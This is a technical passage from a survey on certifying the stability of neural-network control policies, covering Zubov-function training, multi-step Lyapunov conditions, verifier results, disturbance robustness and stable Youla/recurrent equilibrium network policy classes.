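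A correct check can still be useless if the target state is not an equilibrium, because the claimed guarantee of convergence to that state then fails. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined the code that Chang and co-authors had published for a vehicle following a curved path. The policy always outputs zero steering at the supposed equilibrium, but staying on the curve requires some steering. They found a similar error in policies released with a 2024 method. One applies a force of 0.37 to a mass that should be at rest, so the mass moves away.

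### Training towards the stability boundary

An ordinary Lyapunov function only has to fall, and its level sets may fit the region of attraction badly. A theorem by Zubov describes the exact region. For a loop in continuous time, one suitable function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫|x(t)|² dt),

where a is a positive constant and the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x. If the trajectory settles fast enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. Under the theorem's conditions, the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

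The loop dx/dt = −x + x³, for example, converges to zero only from |x| < 1. With a = 1, evaluating the integral gives

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²),

which is 0 at the equilibrium and reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. For a neural policy there is no such formula, so the two-stage method of Li and colleagues trains a network to approximate W while it trains the policy. To avoid simulating each trajectory to the end, the method simulates a short piece and uses the network's own estimate for the remainder. Pieces of about 0.05 seconds are often enough.

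For a pole on a cart, the final region of attraction fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside it. Li and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to find training states, some inside the current estimate of the region and others where the network's output is close to 1. They also expand the box during training to include every state that the converging trajectories visit. For a mass pushed by a limited force (the double integrator), the box grows from ±1 in both position and velocity to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

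The second stage is the counterexample cycle. The final proof shows that V decreases wherever its value is between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory in {V ≤ c₂} can leave through the sides of the box. So every trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c₂} enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time and stays there. This inner set is the gap around the equilibrium, which takes up less than 0.1% of the region in the examples. If verification finds a counterexample near one of the levels, the algorithm adjusts that level and continues, keeping the boxes already verified.

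Li and colleagues report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. The evidence differs between systems.

| System | States | Region compared with the best earlier method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | 2 | 2.3 to 6 times | Proof in 3 to 4 seconds |
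| Pole on a cart | 4 | 330 times | Proof in 21 hours |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 380 times | No counterexample found by gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 150,000 times | No counterexample found by gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No earlier result | No counterexample found by gradient search |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | No earlier result | Over a million simulated trajectories converged |

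The proved improvements in volume are therefore 2.3 to 6 times with two states and 330 times with four. The figure of 150,000 is for a region without a proof of convergence. Volume ratios also grow quickly with dimension. A factor of 150,000 in six dimensions means a region about 7 times as wide in each direction, and 330 in four dimensions means about 4 times. The earlier methods used discrete-time models, so the problems compared are not identical.

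dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the two-state systems, which makes α,β-CROWN 30 to 10,000 times faster. On the cart, dReal returned no answer. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation with α,β-CROWN proved only that trajectories never leave the inner set {V ≤ 0.2}. That result limits how far the quadrotor can stray from hovering but does not show that it returns.

Simulation alone would have missed problems with the certificates. When Li and colleagues omitted the counterexample stage for the cart and the planar quadrotor, every simulated trajectory still converged, but the gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every run. The policies may well have been stable, but these functions V were not valid proofs of their stability.

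Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, adapt Zubov's approach to plants with state limits. Their cost becomes infinite once a trajectory leaves the allowed set, so the set where their W is below 1 contains exactly the states from which the loop converges without violating a limit. Because a trained network only approximates this W, they too need a verifier to certify a region.

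### Allowing the Lyapunov function to rise

A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top. A simple measure of its distance from upright rises and falls on the way, so a function that falls at every step is hard to find. Long and colleagues require only that a weighted average over the next M steps lie below the present value:

(1/M)[σ₁V(x(t+1)) + … + σ_M V(x(t+M))] < V(x(t)).

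The weights σ are nonnegative, may depend on the state and must average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be lower than the present one. Repeating the argument from that later state gives a decreasing sequence of values at most M steps apart, and the trajectory converges to the equilibrium.

Consider the loop

x₁(t+1) = 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₁(t),

with V = x₁² + x₂². Starting from (0, 1), V rises from 1 to 4 and then drops to 0.16. With weights 0.4 and 1.6 the average is 0.93, below the starting value of 1, and the condition also holds from every other nonzero state. The loop has an ordinary Lyapunov function too, namely V(x(t)) + 0.8V(x(t+1)). The multi-step condition lets V stay simple by moving the prediction of future states into the test.

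For the discounted doubling plant, the two-step bound of 0.623 on the discount factor comes from weights of 1.54 and 0.46. Larger values of M bring the bound closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

Long and colleagues apply the condition to policies trained by standard RL algorithms. Their V is the sum of the value function the algorithm has already learned, a correction from a second network, and a small multiple of |x|². A third network outputs the condition's weights. Their pendulum's motor can produce only a fifth of the maximum torque from gravity, so the policy must build up momentum. They use M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for swinging up a pole on a cart.

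The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for three pendulum policies and at all 1,000,000 sampled states for two cart policies. Long and colleagues did not test a third cart policy this way because it fails to stabilise the cart from some starting states. These checks suggest that violations are rare but do not prove that there are none.

The checks also omit a ball around the equilibrium, because RL policies often settle near the target instead of exactly on it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum, or a lean of about 3 degrees. For the cart it is 0.5, which includes a motionless pole leaning by almost 29 degrees. The result would still hold if the pole kept swinging inside the ball.

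Long and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to prove stability for fixed-weight policies trained jointly with V. The table gives the volume of the certified region.

| System | States | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, while the others grow by about 10%. Verification takes longer for larger M because the software must bound each intermediate state. The proofs cover a pendulum whose motor can produce about eight times gravity's maximum torque, enough to lift the rod directly, but not the weak-motor pendulum. Long and colleagues say that verifying an RL policy together with a learned V and state-dependent weights remains computationally difficult with existing tools.

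The size of the training box may matter more than the number of steps. Long and colleagues use a fixed box of ±12 radians and ±12 radians per second. For a pendulum with the same ratio of motor torque to gravity, Li and colleagues let the box grow to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second. Their certified region has an area of about 2,950, which is 33 times that of Long and colleagues, although the time models differ. Both areas count angles beyond a full turn as separate states, so part of the difference comes from states in which the pendulum first has to unwind.

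### What limits the dimension

If a proof needs boxes a tenth as wide as the region, it takes 100 boxes in two dimensions, a million in six and a trillion in twelve. Verifiers avoid much of this work by using large boxes where loose bounds are enough. However, Wei and colleagues, who use a similar method, report that the computation required grows rapidly with the number of states and can become prohibitive.

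Continuous-time proofs are even harder because ∇V · f multiplies terms that both vary with the state. A single linear bound on a product can be off by as much as the product of the two ranges, so the verifier has to divide the state space into small boxes.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools ranked in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The tools were tested on 25 sets of problems, earning 10 points for a correct answer and losing 150 for a wrong one. The time limits for all problems in a set could total at most six hours, less than a third of the time the 21-hour proof for the cart took. α,β-CROWN came first. Its developers report that the 2025 version has a new step that can cut the size and running time of Lyapunov problems by more than half by discarding parts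 of a box that need no further checking.

Many competition problems have far more inputs than a robot has states. A typical one is to determine whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. Such problems can be tractable because each pixel varies only slightly and the verifier can split on whether a neuron is on or off instead of splitting the inputs. By contrast, a useful region of attraction has to be wide in every state variable.

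Yarbrough and colleagues reduce the work by making V a ReLU network. This makes V piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and the verifier only has to bound the plant and policy. Their program lists all the pieces and checks them in parallel. For a two-joint robot arm with four states and a neural policy, it checked 3,010 pieces and finished in 53 minutes. Two dReal-based tools ran out of time after an hour, and the two-stage method's software stopped with an error.

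The same program also handled a ten-state epidemic model in 77 seconds. This does not show that it could handle a ten-state robot, because the epidemic model has no controller, its equations contain only products of two states, and V had just 107 pieces.

Yarbrough and colleagues treat the entire box as certified, but a falling V does not keep trajectories inside a box. One of their examples is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

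on the box from −10 to 10 in both variables. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the box immediately. Without a further argument, the proof covers only the largest set {V ≤ c} that fits inside.

Training can also make verification easier. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so the training loss can include them. The 2026 tutorial reports that this made a planar quadrotor's certificate five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

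### Why these proofs give no disturbance bound

Every proof in this section uses the exact next state or derivative, with no disturbance. A verifier would accept V = x² for both of Sontag's loops from the first section on the box |x| ≤ 10, excluding a small region around zero, but only one of the loops stays bounded under a constant disturbance of 1.

A strict decrease does leave some room for disturbances. Suppose that moving the state by d changes V by at most L|d|. In discrete time, the disturbed next state then satisfies

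V(g(x) + d) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + L|d|.

Trajectories therefore stay in {V < ρ} if |d| is at most κρ/L and the disturbance does not push them out of the box. With κ = 0.001, ρ = 1 and L = 10, this bound on |d| is 0.0001. The nominal check does not compute L, and the two-stage method requires V to decrease but sets no minimum rate. Some positive tolerance exists outside the gap, but the proof does not give its size.

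The same is true of model errors. Long and colleagues prove stability for equations that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, which only approximate a pendulum's continuous motion. A heavier weight or a late measurement would also change the loop. To cover such effects, the verifier has to check the inequality for every disturbance and parameter value in a stated range, and each disturbance or parameter adds a dimension to the box.

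## Computer-verified guarantees with disturbances and model error

Including the disturbance in the check is enough to tell Sontag's two loops apart. With V = x² and any disturbance of size up to D, the first loop satisfies

dV/dt ≤ 2|x| · [(x² + 1)D − |x|].

For D = 0.4, the bracket is negative when 0.5 < |x| < 2, so V decreases there and every trajectory that starts with |x| < 2 approaches the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. For D = 1, the bracket is positive everywhere and the proof correctly fails. In the second loop, 2|x| + |x|³ replaces |x|, and for D = 1, V decreases whenever |x| > 0.57.

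### One function for every disturbance

For a discrete-time loop x(t+1) = g(x, d), the verifier has to search over pairs of a state and a disturbance. Li and colleagues give a suitable condition for α,β-CROWN. For every x in the box B with V(x) ≤ ρ, and every d with ψ(d) ≤ ν, it requires

V(g(x, d)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d) and g(x, d) ∈ B.

The function ψ measures the disturbance's size and could be a multiple of |d|². V may now rise, but by no more than ψ(d). If ν is at most κρ, the state cannot leave the region, because (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

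V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)) + ν/κ,

which is an input-to-state stability bound for a limited region and a limited disturbance.

For the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t), the choices V = x², κ = ½ and ψ = 2d² work, since

0.5x² + 2d² − (0.5x + d)² = (0.5x − d)² ≥ 0.

The state therefore settles within 2 sup|d|, which is exactly what the geometric series gives. For a learned loop, the bound can be much looser if κ is small or ψ is large.

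Uncertain parameters can also become extra inputs to the verifier, but requiring one V for all parameter values may be stricter than an engineer needs. Take the earlier loop x₁(t+1) = 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.2x₁(t), and a second loop with 2 and 0.2 exchanged. Both are stable, but if the plant alternates between them, one state variable quadruples every two steps. No single V can therefore decrease for both loops, and a verifier will fail to find one. That failure is correct if the parameter can change at any time. If the parameter is unknown but constant, the failure is unnecessary, because a V that depends on the parameter could still prove stability.

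A persistent disturbance also keeps the loop from settling at its equilibrium. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, therefore replace the equilibrium with a robust invariant set, which the state cannot leave under any admissible disturbance. Their work extends the earlier Zubov method for plants with state limits. The cost at each step depends on the set of all states that the disturbances could have produced by then. These costs have a finite sum exactly when every disturbance sequence leads from the starting state to the invariant set without violating a state limit. Serry and colleagues also prove that convergence from such a starting state is uniform, so the state comes within a given distance of the invariant set within the same time limit for every disturbance sequence.

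During training, they approximate each set of reachable states by simulating randomly chosen disturbances, which could miss the worst one. The final check covers every disturbance. If c₁ and c₂ are two levels of the learned function V, the verifier must prove for all d in the allowed set that

c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂ implies V(g(x, d)) ≤ V(x) − ε,

and that the state respects its limits and stays in the box. This proves that trajectories reach {V ≤ c₁}, so somebody must already have shown that this inner set is safe and leads to the target. For an equilibrium that the disturbances do not move, Serry and colleagues derive such a set from standard Lyapunov analysis. For a general invariant set, which is what a persistent wind produces, they describe finding one as an open problem.

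### Robust dissipativity

Junnarkar and colleagues combine outside disturbances and model error in one condition. Their loop has a disturbance d, an output e that should stay small, and an uncertain block Δ with input p and output q:

x(t+1) = F(x, q, d), p = G(x, q, d), e = H(x, q, d), q = Δ(p).

A quadratic constraint limits what Δ can do. The storage function V is nonnegative and zero at the equilibrium, and one can think of it as stored energy. The supply rate s(d, e) is the most energy that the loop may gain in one step. The loop is robustly dissipative on a region {V ≤ ρ} if two conditions hold for every state in the region, every disturbance up to a given size and every q that the constraint allows:

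1. V(F(x, q, d)) ≤ ρ, so the state never leaves the region.
2. V(F(x, q, d)) − V(x) ≤ s(d, e), so V never rises by more than the supply.

The choice of s determines what the proof guarantees. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², summing condition 2 over time gives

|e(0)|² + |e(1)|² + … ≤ V(x(0)) + γ²(|d(0)|² + |d(1)|² + …),

which bounds the loop's gain by γ, apart from the effect of the starting state. With s = 0, V can never rise. That alone would not prove convergence, but α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities, so V must actually fall. The check leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, of radius about 0.03 in the combined space of x, q and d.

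Condition 1 is necessary because condition 2 lets V rise while a disturbance acts. Without condition 1, a series of disturbances could push the state out of the region where condition 2 has been verified.

The verifier needs a box for q, but the constraint may not set a fixed limit on q. If the constraint is |q| ≤ α|p|, one can write q = α r p, where r ranges from −1 to 1 and gives exactly the errors the constraint allows. The verifier then searches over r and uses the plant's exact equations for everything else. A matrix-inequality proof would also have to use quadratic constraints in place of the sine in the pendulum's equation and the motor's torque limit.

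### A pendulum with a disturbance or an actuator error

Junnarkar and colleagues use a pendulum as their test plant. It has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.75 Nm, about 2% more than the largest torque gravity can exert on the pendulum. The policy receives the angle and velocity, and has two memory states and eight ReLU neurons. The closed loop therefore has four states, and the disturbance or the actuator error adds a fifth dimension to the box that the verifier checks.

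In the first experiment, a disturbance of up to 0.075 Nm, a tenth of the motor's limit, adds to the torque. The proof must show that the gain from this disturbance to the angle and velocity is at most 100. The second experiment has no disturbance and a supply rate of zero, but the motor's torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%.

Training starts from a policy and a quadratic V designed with matrix inequalities. A small network multiplies V by a state-dependent factor, between 0.5 and 1.5 in the first experiment and between 0.75 and 1.25 in the second. Training then follows the usual counterexample cycle with a growing box, except that each counterexample combines a state, a disturbance and an error. An additional loss term rewards a larger region. After training, α,β-CROWN tests different values of ρ to find the largest region it can verify.

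The areas below are in rad · rad/s, and the times, in minutes, include training.

| Method | Area with the disturbance | Time | Area with the actuator error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Verifier, before training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Verifier, V trained, policy fixed | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Verifier, V and policy trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

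The certified area in the first experiment grows 78-fold from the first row to the last, but most of the increase comes from a better proof rather than a better policy. The first two rows use the same policy and the same quadratic V, so the verifier alone makes the area 51 times as large. Training both V and the policy multiplies it by another 1.5. With the actuator error, the two factors are 7.6 and 1.35. The matrix method takes about two seconds, so it remains useful for designing a starting policy.

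α,β-CROWN verified nearly all of the region where gradient search found no violation. For the jointly trained loop with the disturbance, that region had an area of 13.1, of which α,β-CROWN verified 12.5. Before training, the two areas were equal.

Each area is a projection of a four-dimensional region onto angle and velocity. It includes every pair of angle and velocity for which some value of the policy's memory puts the whole state inside the region. The guarantee for a given starting angle and velocity therefore holds only if the engineer initialises the memory to such a value. If the memory always starts at zero, the certified area may be smaller.

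Part of the difference between the experiments is physical and doesn't depend on the proof technique. After countering the worst disturbance, the motor has 0.675 Nm of torque left, enough to hold the rod at angles up to 66 degrees from upright. A motor that delivers 25% less than commanded can produce at most 0.56 Nm and hold the rod only up to 50 degrees. If the rod is released at rest from an angle larger than the motor can hold, up to a point past horizontal, it falls further whatever the policy commands.

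The gain of 100 is a weak requirement. Under a constant disturbance of 0.075 Nm, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5, and 7.5 radians is more than a full turn. Since a linear policy lets the rod lean by τ/(k − m g l) under a steady torque τ, a gain of 100 would permit a stiffness k only 1.4% above the minimum for stability. The invariance of the region is more useful under a steady push. The gain bound also shows that the rod returns close to upright after a push of finite energy, because the sum of squared deviations is then finite. Proving that the rod stays close to upright during a steady push would require a much smaller gain or a second, smaller invariant region.

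The theorem allows disturbance and model error to act together, but the experiments test them one at a time. Testing them together would require a six-dimensional box. The second experiment already took three and a half times as long as the first, although both used boxes with the same number of dimensions.

The bound on the actuator error applies at every instant. It covers a motor whose strength drifts between 75% and 125% of its assumed value, or one that responds nonlinearly within those limits. A delayed motor violates the bound because it is still applying the earlier torque when the command passes through zero, where the error must also be zero. The same problem arises if the motor needs time to build up torque or if the rod bends. An integral quadratic constraint could describe such effects, and Junnarkar and colleagues name this extension as future work.

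The certificate almost covers a heavier weight. Gravity accelerates the rod by (g/l) sin θ whatever the mass, so extra mass acts like a weaker motor combined with less friction. A weight 20% above the model's reduces the effect of the motor's torque to 83%, which is within the allowance, but the certificate assumes the original friction. It doesn't cover sensor noise or errors in length, which change the gravity term. The proof also uses a discrete-time model with steps of 0.01 seconds.

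### Robust control Lyapunov functions

Wei and colleagues avoid the extra dimension for the disturbance. Their plants run in continuous time, and the disturbance enters as an added term:

dx/dt = f(x, u) + G d(t, x), with |d| ≤ ε(x).

The derivative of V is then linear in d, so its largest possible value has a formula,

∇V · f(x, π(x)) + |∇V G| ε(x),

and the verifier only has to search over x. V is a robust control Lyapunov function if this expression is below −ω(x), for some positive function ω, at every state in the region farther than μ from the equilibrium. The ball of radius μ must also lie inside a level set {V ≤ c} that fits in the box. Trajectories that start in the level set then stay in it, and they end up within an ultimate bound that is at least μ.

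V and the policy are Lipschitz networks, so their weights limit how fast the output can change with the input. For V, the weights also give explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives. The verifier can then estimate V over a small box from its value and slope at the centre, with an error proportional to the square of the box's width, whereas the error from using the value alone is proportional to the width. If a proof needs an accuracy of one part in a million, using the slope reduces the worst-case number of boxes in two dimensions from the order of 10¹² to 10⁶. Limiting V in this way is a minor restriction in principle, since multiplying a valid V by a small constant leaves it valid.

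The times below are for proving the decrease condition on a graphics processor, with a two-layer network for V.

| System | States | Disturbance | μ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Torque of 0.1 Nm plus friction; motor limit 15 Nm | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | Turning-rate error of 0.1 rad/s | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order benchmark | 3 | 0.1, added to an action of up to 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
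| Pole on a cart | 4 | Friction of 0.02 N; force limit 80 N | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | Vertical force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

The arm has two more states than any of the systems that α,β-CROWN handled in the previous section. For the pendulum, the certified region fills 72% of the box, compared with 23% for a standard linear-quadratic policy and 29% for the method of Chang and co-authors. For the third-order benchmark, it fills 40%, compared with 0.1% for the linear-quadratic policy and 2.6% for Chang's method. For the cart, it fills 5.4%, compared with 0.2% for the linear-quadratic policy.

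The disturbances, however, are tiny for the larger systems. The quadrotor can cancel a sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² by tilting 0.02 degrees. The force on the arm equals the weight of 2.5 grams. The quadrotor's box is also small, with positions up to 0.4 m and tilts up to 17 degrees. This helps explain why the proof takes minutes, while the two-stage method needed 58 hours for a weaker result over a much larger region.

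The guaranteed accuracy is also modest. With a policy of stiffness 2mgl, a steady torque of 0.1 Nm would make the pendulum lean by about 0.6 degrees, but the certificate guarantees nothing tighter than the ball of radius 0.3, which includes a lean of 17 degrees.

For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease is ω(x) = 10⁻⁶|x|. At that rate alone, the quadrotor's V could take almost ten days to fall by 0.1. In 200 simulations the quadrotor settled in two seconds on average, so the proof gives very little information about speed. Such a small rate also leaves almost no margin for a disturbance larger than the assumed one. The algorithm may also accept a condition once its upper and lower bounds agree to within 10⁻⁶. That tolerance exceeds the required decrease wherever |x| is below 1, so a run that ended by this rule would not strictly prove that V falls.

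The bound ε(x) can also cover model error. If the difference between the true and assumed equations is zero at the equilibrium and changes at a rate of at most K₁ with the state and K₂ with the action, Wei and colleagues set

ε(x) = (K₁ + K₂ L)|x|,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. This can be very conservative for an aggressive policy. Their pendulum policy has L = 38, and its mass and length are both 1. A 25% actuator error therefore becomes a disturbance of up to 9.5|x|, almost as strong as gravity near upright, and the proof has to allow it to push in the worst direction. The actual error is proportional to the motor's torque and can only strengthen or weaken it. Writing the error as α r p, as in the dissipativity proof, keeps that information.

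Wei and colleagues propose handling uncertain parameters by checking the decrease condition for every parameter value. If the parameters enter the equations linearly and their range is a polytope, checking its corners is enough. Otherwise, the verifier has to search over the parameters as well. The six experiments do not include such a search.

### Random disturbances

Random disturbances need a different condition, because V may rise by chance on any particular trajectory. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, require V to fall on average. Their model is the stochastic differential equation

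dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The average rate of change of V is

LV = ∇V · f + ½ tr(σᵀ ∇²V σ),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. The last term appears because random steps in both directions raise the average of a curved function. For dx = −x dt + s x dB and V = x², it gives LV = (s² − 2)x², so V falls on average only if s is below √2.

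If LV is negative throughout {V < c} except at the equilibrium, then a trajectory from x(0) stays in this set and converges with a probability of at least

1 − V(x(0))/c.

If each trajectory is stopped when it leaves the set, the average of V never exceeds V(x(0)). A trajectory that leaves has V = c at that moment, so the probability of leaving is at most V(x(0))/c.

The example is a two-state Van der Pol oscillator with no controller. Each state variable receives noise proportional to itself, with a factor of 0.5. Near the equilibrium, a quadratic V would fall at a rate of 1.56x₁² + 1.37x₂² without noise. The noise cancels 0.56x₁² + 0.37x₂² of that, which leaves |x|². The solver dReal proved the condition for this V on an ellipse of area 4.4.

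Su and colleagues then trained a network with three layers of ten neurons to approximate a random version of Zubov's function, using 100 simulations per training state. dReal could verify the network's decrease condition only away from the equilibrium, so the proof combines the network with the quadratic function. The probability of convergence is at least the probability of reaching the inner ellipse multiplied by the probability of converging from there. The resulting region is larger than those they obtained from the quadratic function alone or from a sum-of-squares search.

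These regions are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the guaranteed probability falls to zero at the boundary. For a quadratic V, a guarantee of at least 95% requires V(x(0)) ≤ 0.05c. States that meet this condition make up 5% of the region in two dimensions, or an area of 0.22 for the ellipse above, and would make up about 0.01% in six dimensions.

Noise can also carry a trajectory into the region of attraction. From one starting state outside the noise-free region, more than 10% of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged. Noise enlarges the region in this example in the sense that states outside the old boundary gain a positive chance of converging, though states inside it may no longer be certain to converge.

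### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case certificate holds for every disturbance within its bound, even one timed to do the most damage, and it needs no probabilities. If a digital controller acts 100 times a second and each disturbance is an independent Gaussian, the disturbance exceeds a bound of three standard deviations about every four seconds on average, and a bound of five about every five hours. A single violation need not destabilise the loop, but the proof no longer applies after it. Raising the bound makes violations rarer but reduces the region that a verifier can certify.

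A probabilistic certificate has no such cut-off, but it depends on the noise model. Su and colleagues' theorem assumes that σ is zero at the equilibrium. This fits a randomly varying parameter whose effect disappears at rest, but not gusts or sensor noise, which persist when a quadrotor hovers. With constant noise, LV is positive at the equilibrium for any V that curves upwards there. The state then cannot settle at the equilibrium, and under typical Gaussian noise it eventually leaves any bounded region.

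A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. If LV never exceeds a constant a, the argument above bounds the probability of leaving {V < c} before time T by

(V(x(0)) + aT)/c.

For dx = −x dt + 0.1 dB, starting from zero, with V = x², the bound on the probability of leaving the region |x| < 1 by time T is 0.01T. The bound does not account for the decrease of V away from the equilibrium, so it reaches 1 and becomes useless at T = 100, when the true probability is still negligible.

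Worst-case verification can also cover a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies control loops with a neural policy and a set of admissible perturbations, given a goal set and a list of unsafe states for each step. Such a proof can show that a vehicle reaches its goal without a collision, but not that it stays there after the last step.

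## Policy classes in which every member is stable

Restricting a policy's form before training can ensure that every setting of its weights gives a stable loop. Training can then use any reward and stop at any time without making the loop unstable. If a policy is instead verified after training and the verifier rejects it, the engineer has to train again, and the new policy may also be rejected.

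The doubling plant, now with a disturbance w, shows how this can work:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Suppose an engineer already has the base controller u = −1.5x, which reduces the multiplier to 0.5, and wants to add a learned action ũ. If ũ reacts to the state, it can destabilise the loop. With ũ = 5x, for example, the multiplier becomes 5.5. Now let ũ react to the prediction error instead, which is the measured state minus the state that the model predicted one step earlier:

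e(t) = x(t) − 2x(t−1) − u(t−1).

If the model is exact, e(t) equals w(t−1), whatever the policy has done. With ũ = 5e the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) + 5w(t−1),

and the state settles within 12 sup|w|. Replacing 5 by a larger number, or by any neural network with finite gain, may amplify the disturbance more but cannot make the loop unstable. The learned part only filters an outside signal and forms no feedback loop of its own.

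### The Youla parameterisation

In the 1970s, Youla and co-workers and, concurrently, Kučera used this idea to describe all linear controllers that stabilise a given linear plant. Their result also covers sensors that measure only part of the state. The policy then needs an observer, which estimates the state from past measurements and actions, as a Kalman filter does. At each time step, the policy does the following:

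1. The observer predicts the measurement.
2. Subtracting the prediction from the actual measurement gives the error e.
3. A stable system Q, called the Youla parameter, turns the errors received so far into an extra action ũ.
4. The base controller computes its usual action, and the sum of the two goes to the plant and the observer.

Training changes only Q. To see why the loop stays stable, take a linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) with measurement y = Cx + v. The observer updates its estimate z by

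z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t) + L(y(t) − Cz(t)),

where the matrix L sets how strongly it corrects itself. Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives the estimation error h = x − z:

h(t+1) = (A − LC)h(t) + w(t) − Lv(t).

The action cancels, so the prediction error e = Ch + v depends only on the disturbances and the initial estimation error. Q is therefore again outside any feedback loop, even if it is nonlinear.

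In this setting, every stabilising controller K can be written in this form. Let Q contain copies of the observer, the base controller and K. The copied observer can reconstruct the measurements from the errors, and K computes its action from those measurements. Q outputs K's action minus the base controller's action. Adding the base controller's action to this output gives K's action, which is what the plant receives.

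When the sensors measure the whole state, one-step prediction replaces the observer, as in the doubling plant. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses this version for nonlinear plants that are stable or that a base controller has already stabilised. Because no constraint links the network's weights, the method scales to controllers with orders of magnitude more parameters than constrained formulations allow.

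### Contraction and recurrent equilibrium networks

The method needs a network Q that stays stable however training changes its weights. Two properties make "stable" precise here. A system is contracting if any two trajectories a and b with the same inputs satisfy

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ β αᵗ |xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|

for some β > 0 and some α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It is Lipschitz if a change in its inputs changes its outputs by at most a fixed multiple, apart from an allowance for different starting states. This is stricter than finite gain, which bounds the outputs themselves but lets two similar inputs produce very different outputs.

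For example, the system x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) is contracting. Since |a| and |b| never differ by more than a and b do, the distance between two trajectories with the same input at least halves at every step. If the input changes by at most 1, the state eventually changes by at most 2. Neither bound depends on an equilibrium, which helps when a robot has to follow reference motions that did not occur in training.

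Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a network with these properties built in. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has a memory q and a layer of neurons with outputs η. Apart from constant offsets, its equations are

q(t+1) = A q + B₁ η + B₂ e,
η = φ(D η + C₁ q + D₁ e),
ũ = C₂ q + D₂ η + D₃ e.

The second line is an equation to solve, as in Calafiore and El Ghaoui's implicit networks. Ordinary layered networks and all stable linear systems are special cases.

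A REN is contracting if its weights satisfy a certain linear matrix inequality (LMI). Enforcing an LMI at every training step would be slow for a large network, so Revay and colleagues compute the weights from other numbers that training can change freely. A REN with one memory state and no neurons shows the principle. Write its update as E q(t+1) = F q(t). The condition in the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) then reduces to requiring that, for some P, the matrix

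| | |
|---|---|
| 2E − P | −F |
| −F | P |

be positive definite. This implies F² < (2E − P)P = E² − (E − P)² ≤ E², so the multiplier F/E lies between −1 and 1 and the memory fades. Every matrix of the form XᵀX + εI with ε > 0 is positive definite. Training can therefore adjust X without any constraint, and the program reads P, F and E off the result. A full REN works the same way with a larger matrix, and a similar construction imposes a chosen Lipschitz bound.

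Solving for η at every time step can be slow in large networks. Revay and colleagues avoid this by allowing D nonzero entries only below its diagonal, so the program can compute the neurons one after another. In their experience, the results are often about as good as with an unrestricted D.

### Which guarantees survive

*React to Surprises*, by Barbara, Wang, Megretski and Manchester, combines the Youla form with RENs and derives the resulting guarantees. Its main theorems assume that the base controller already makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz. They also assume that the observer is contracting and Lipschitz, and that it tracks the plant's state without error if it starts from the correct state and neither is disturbed. This last assumption amounts to having an exact model of the plant.

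| Plant | Measurement | Youla parameter Q | Resulting loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial, noisy | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Whole state, no noise | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
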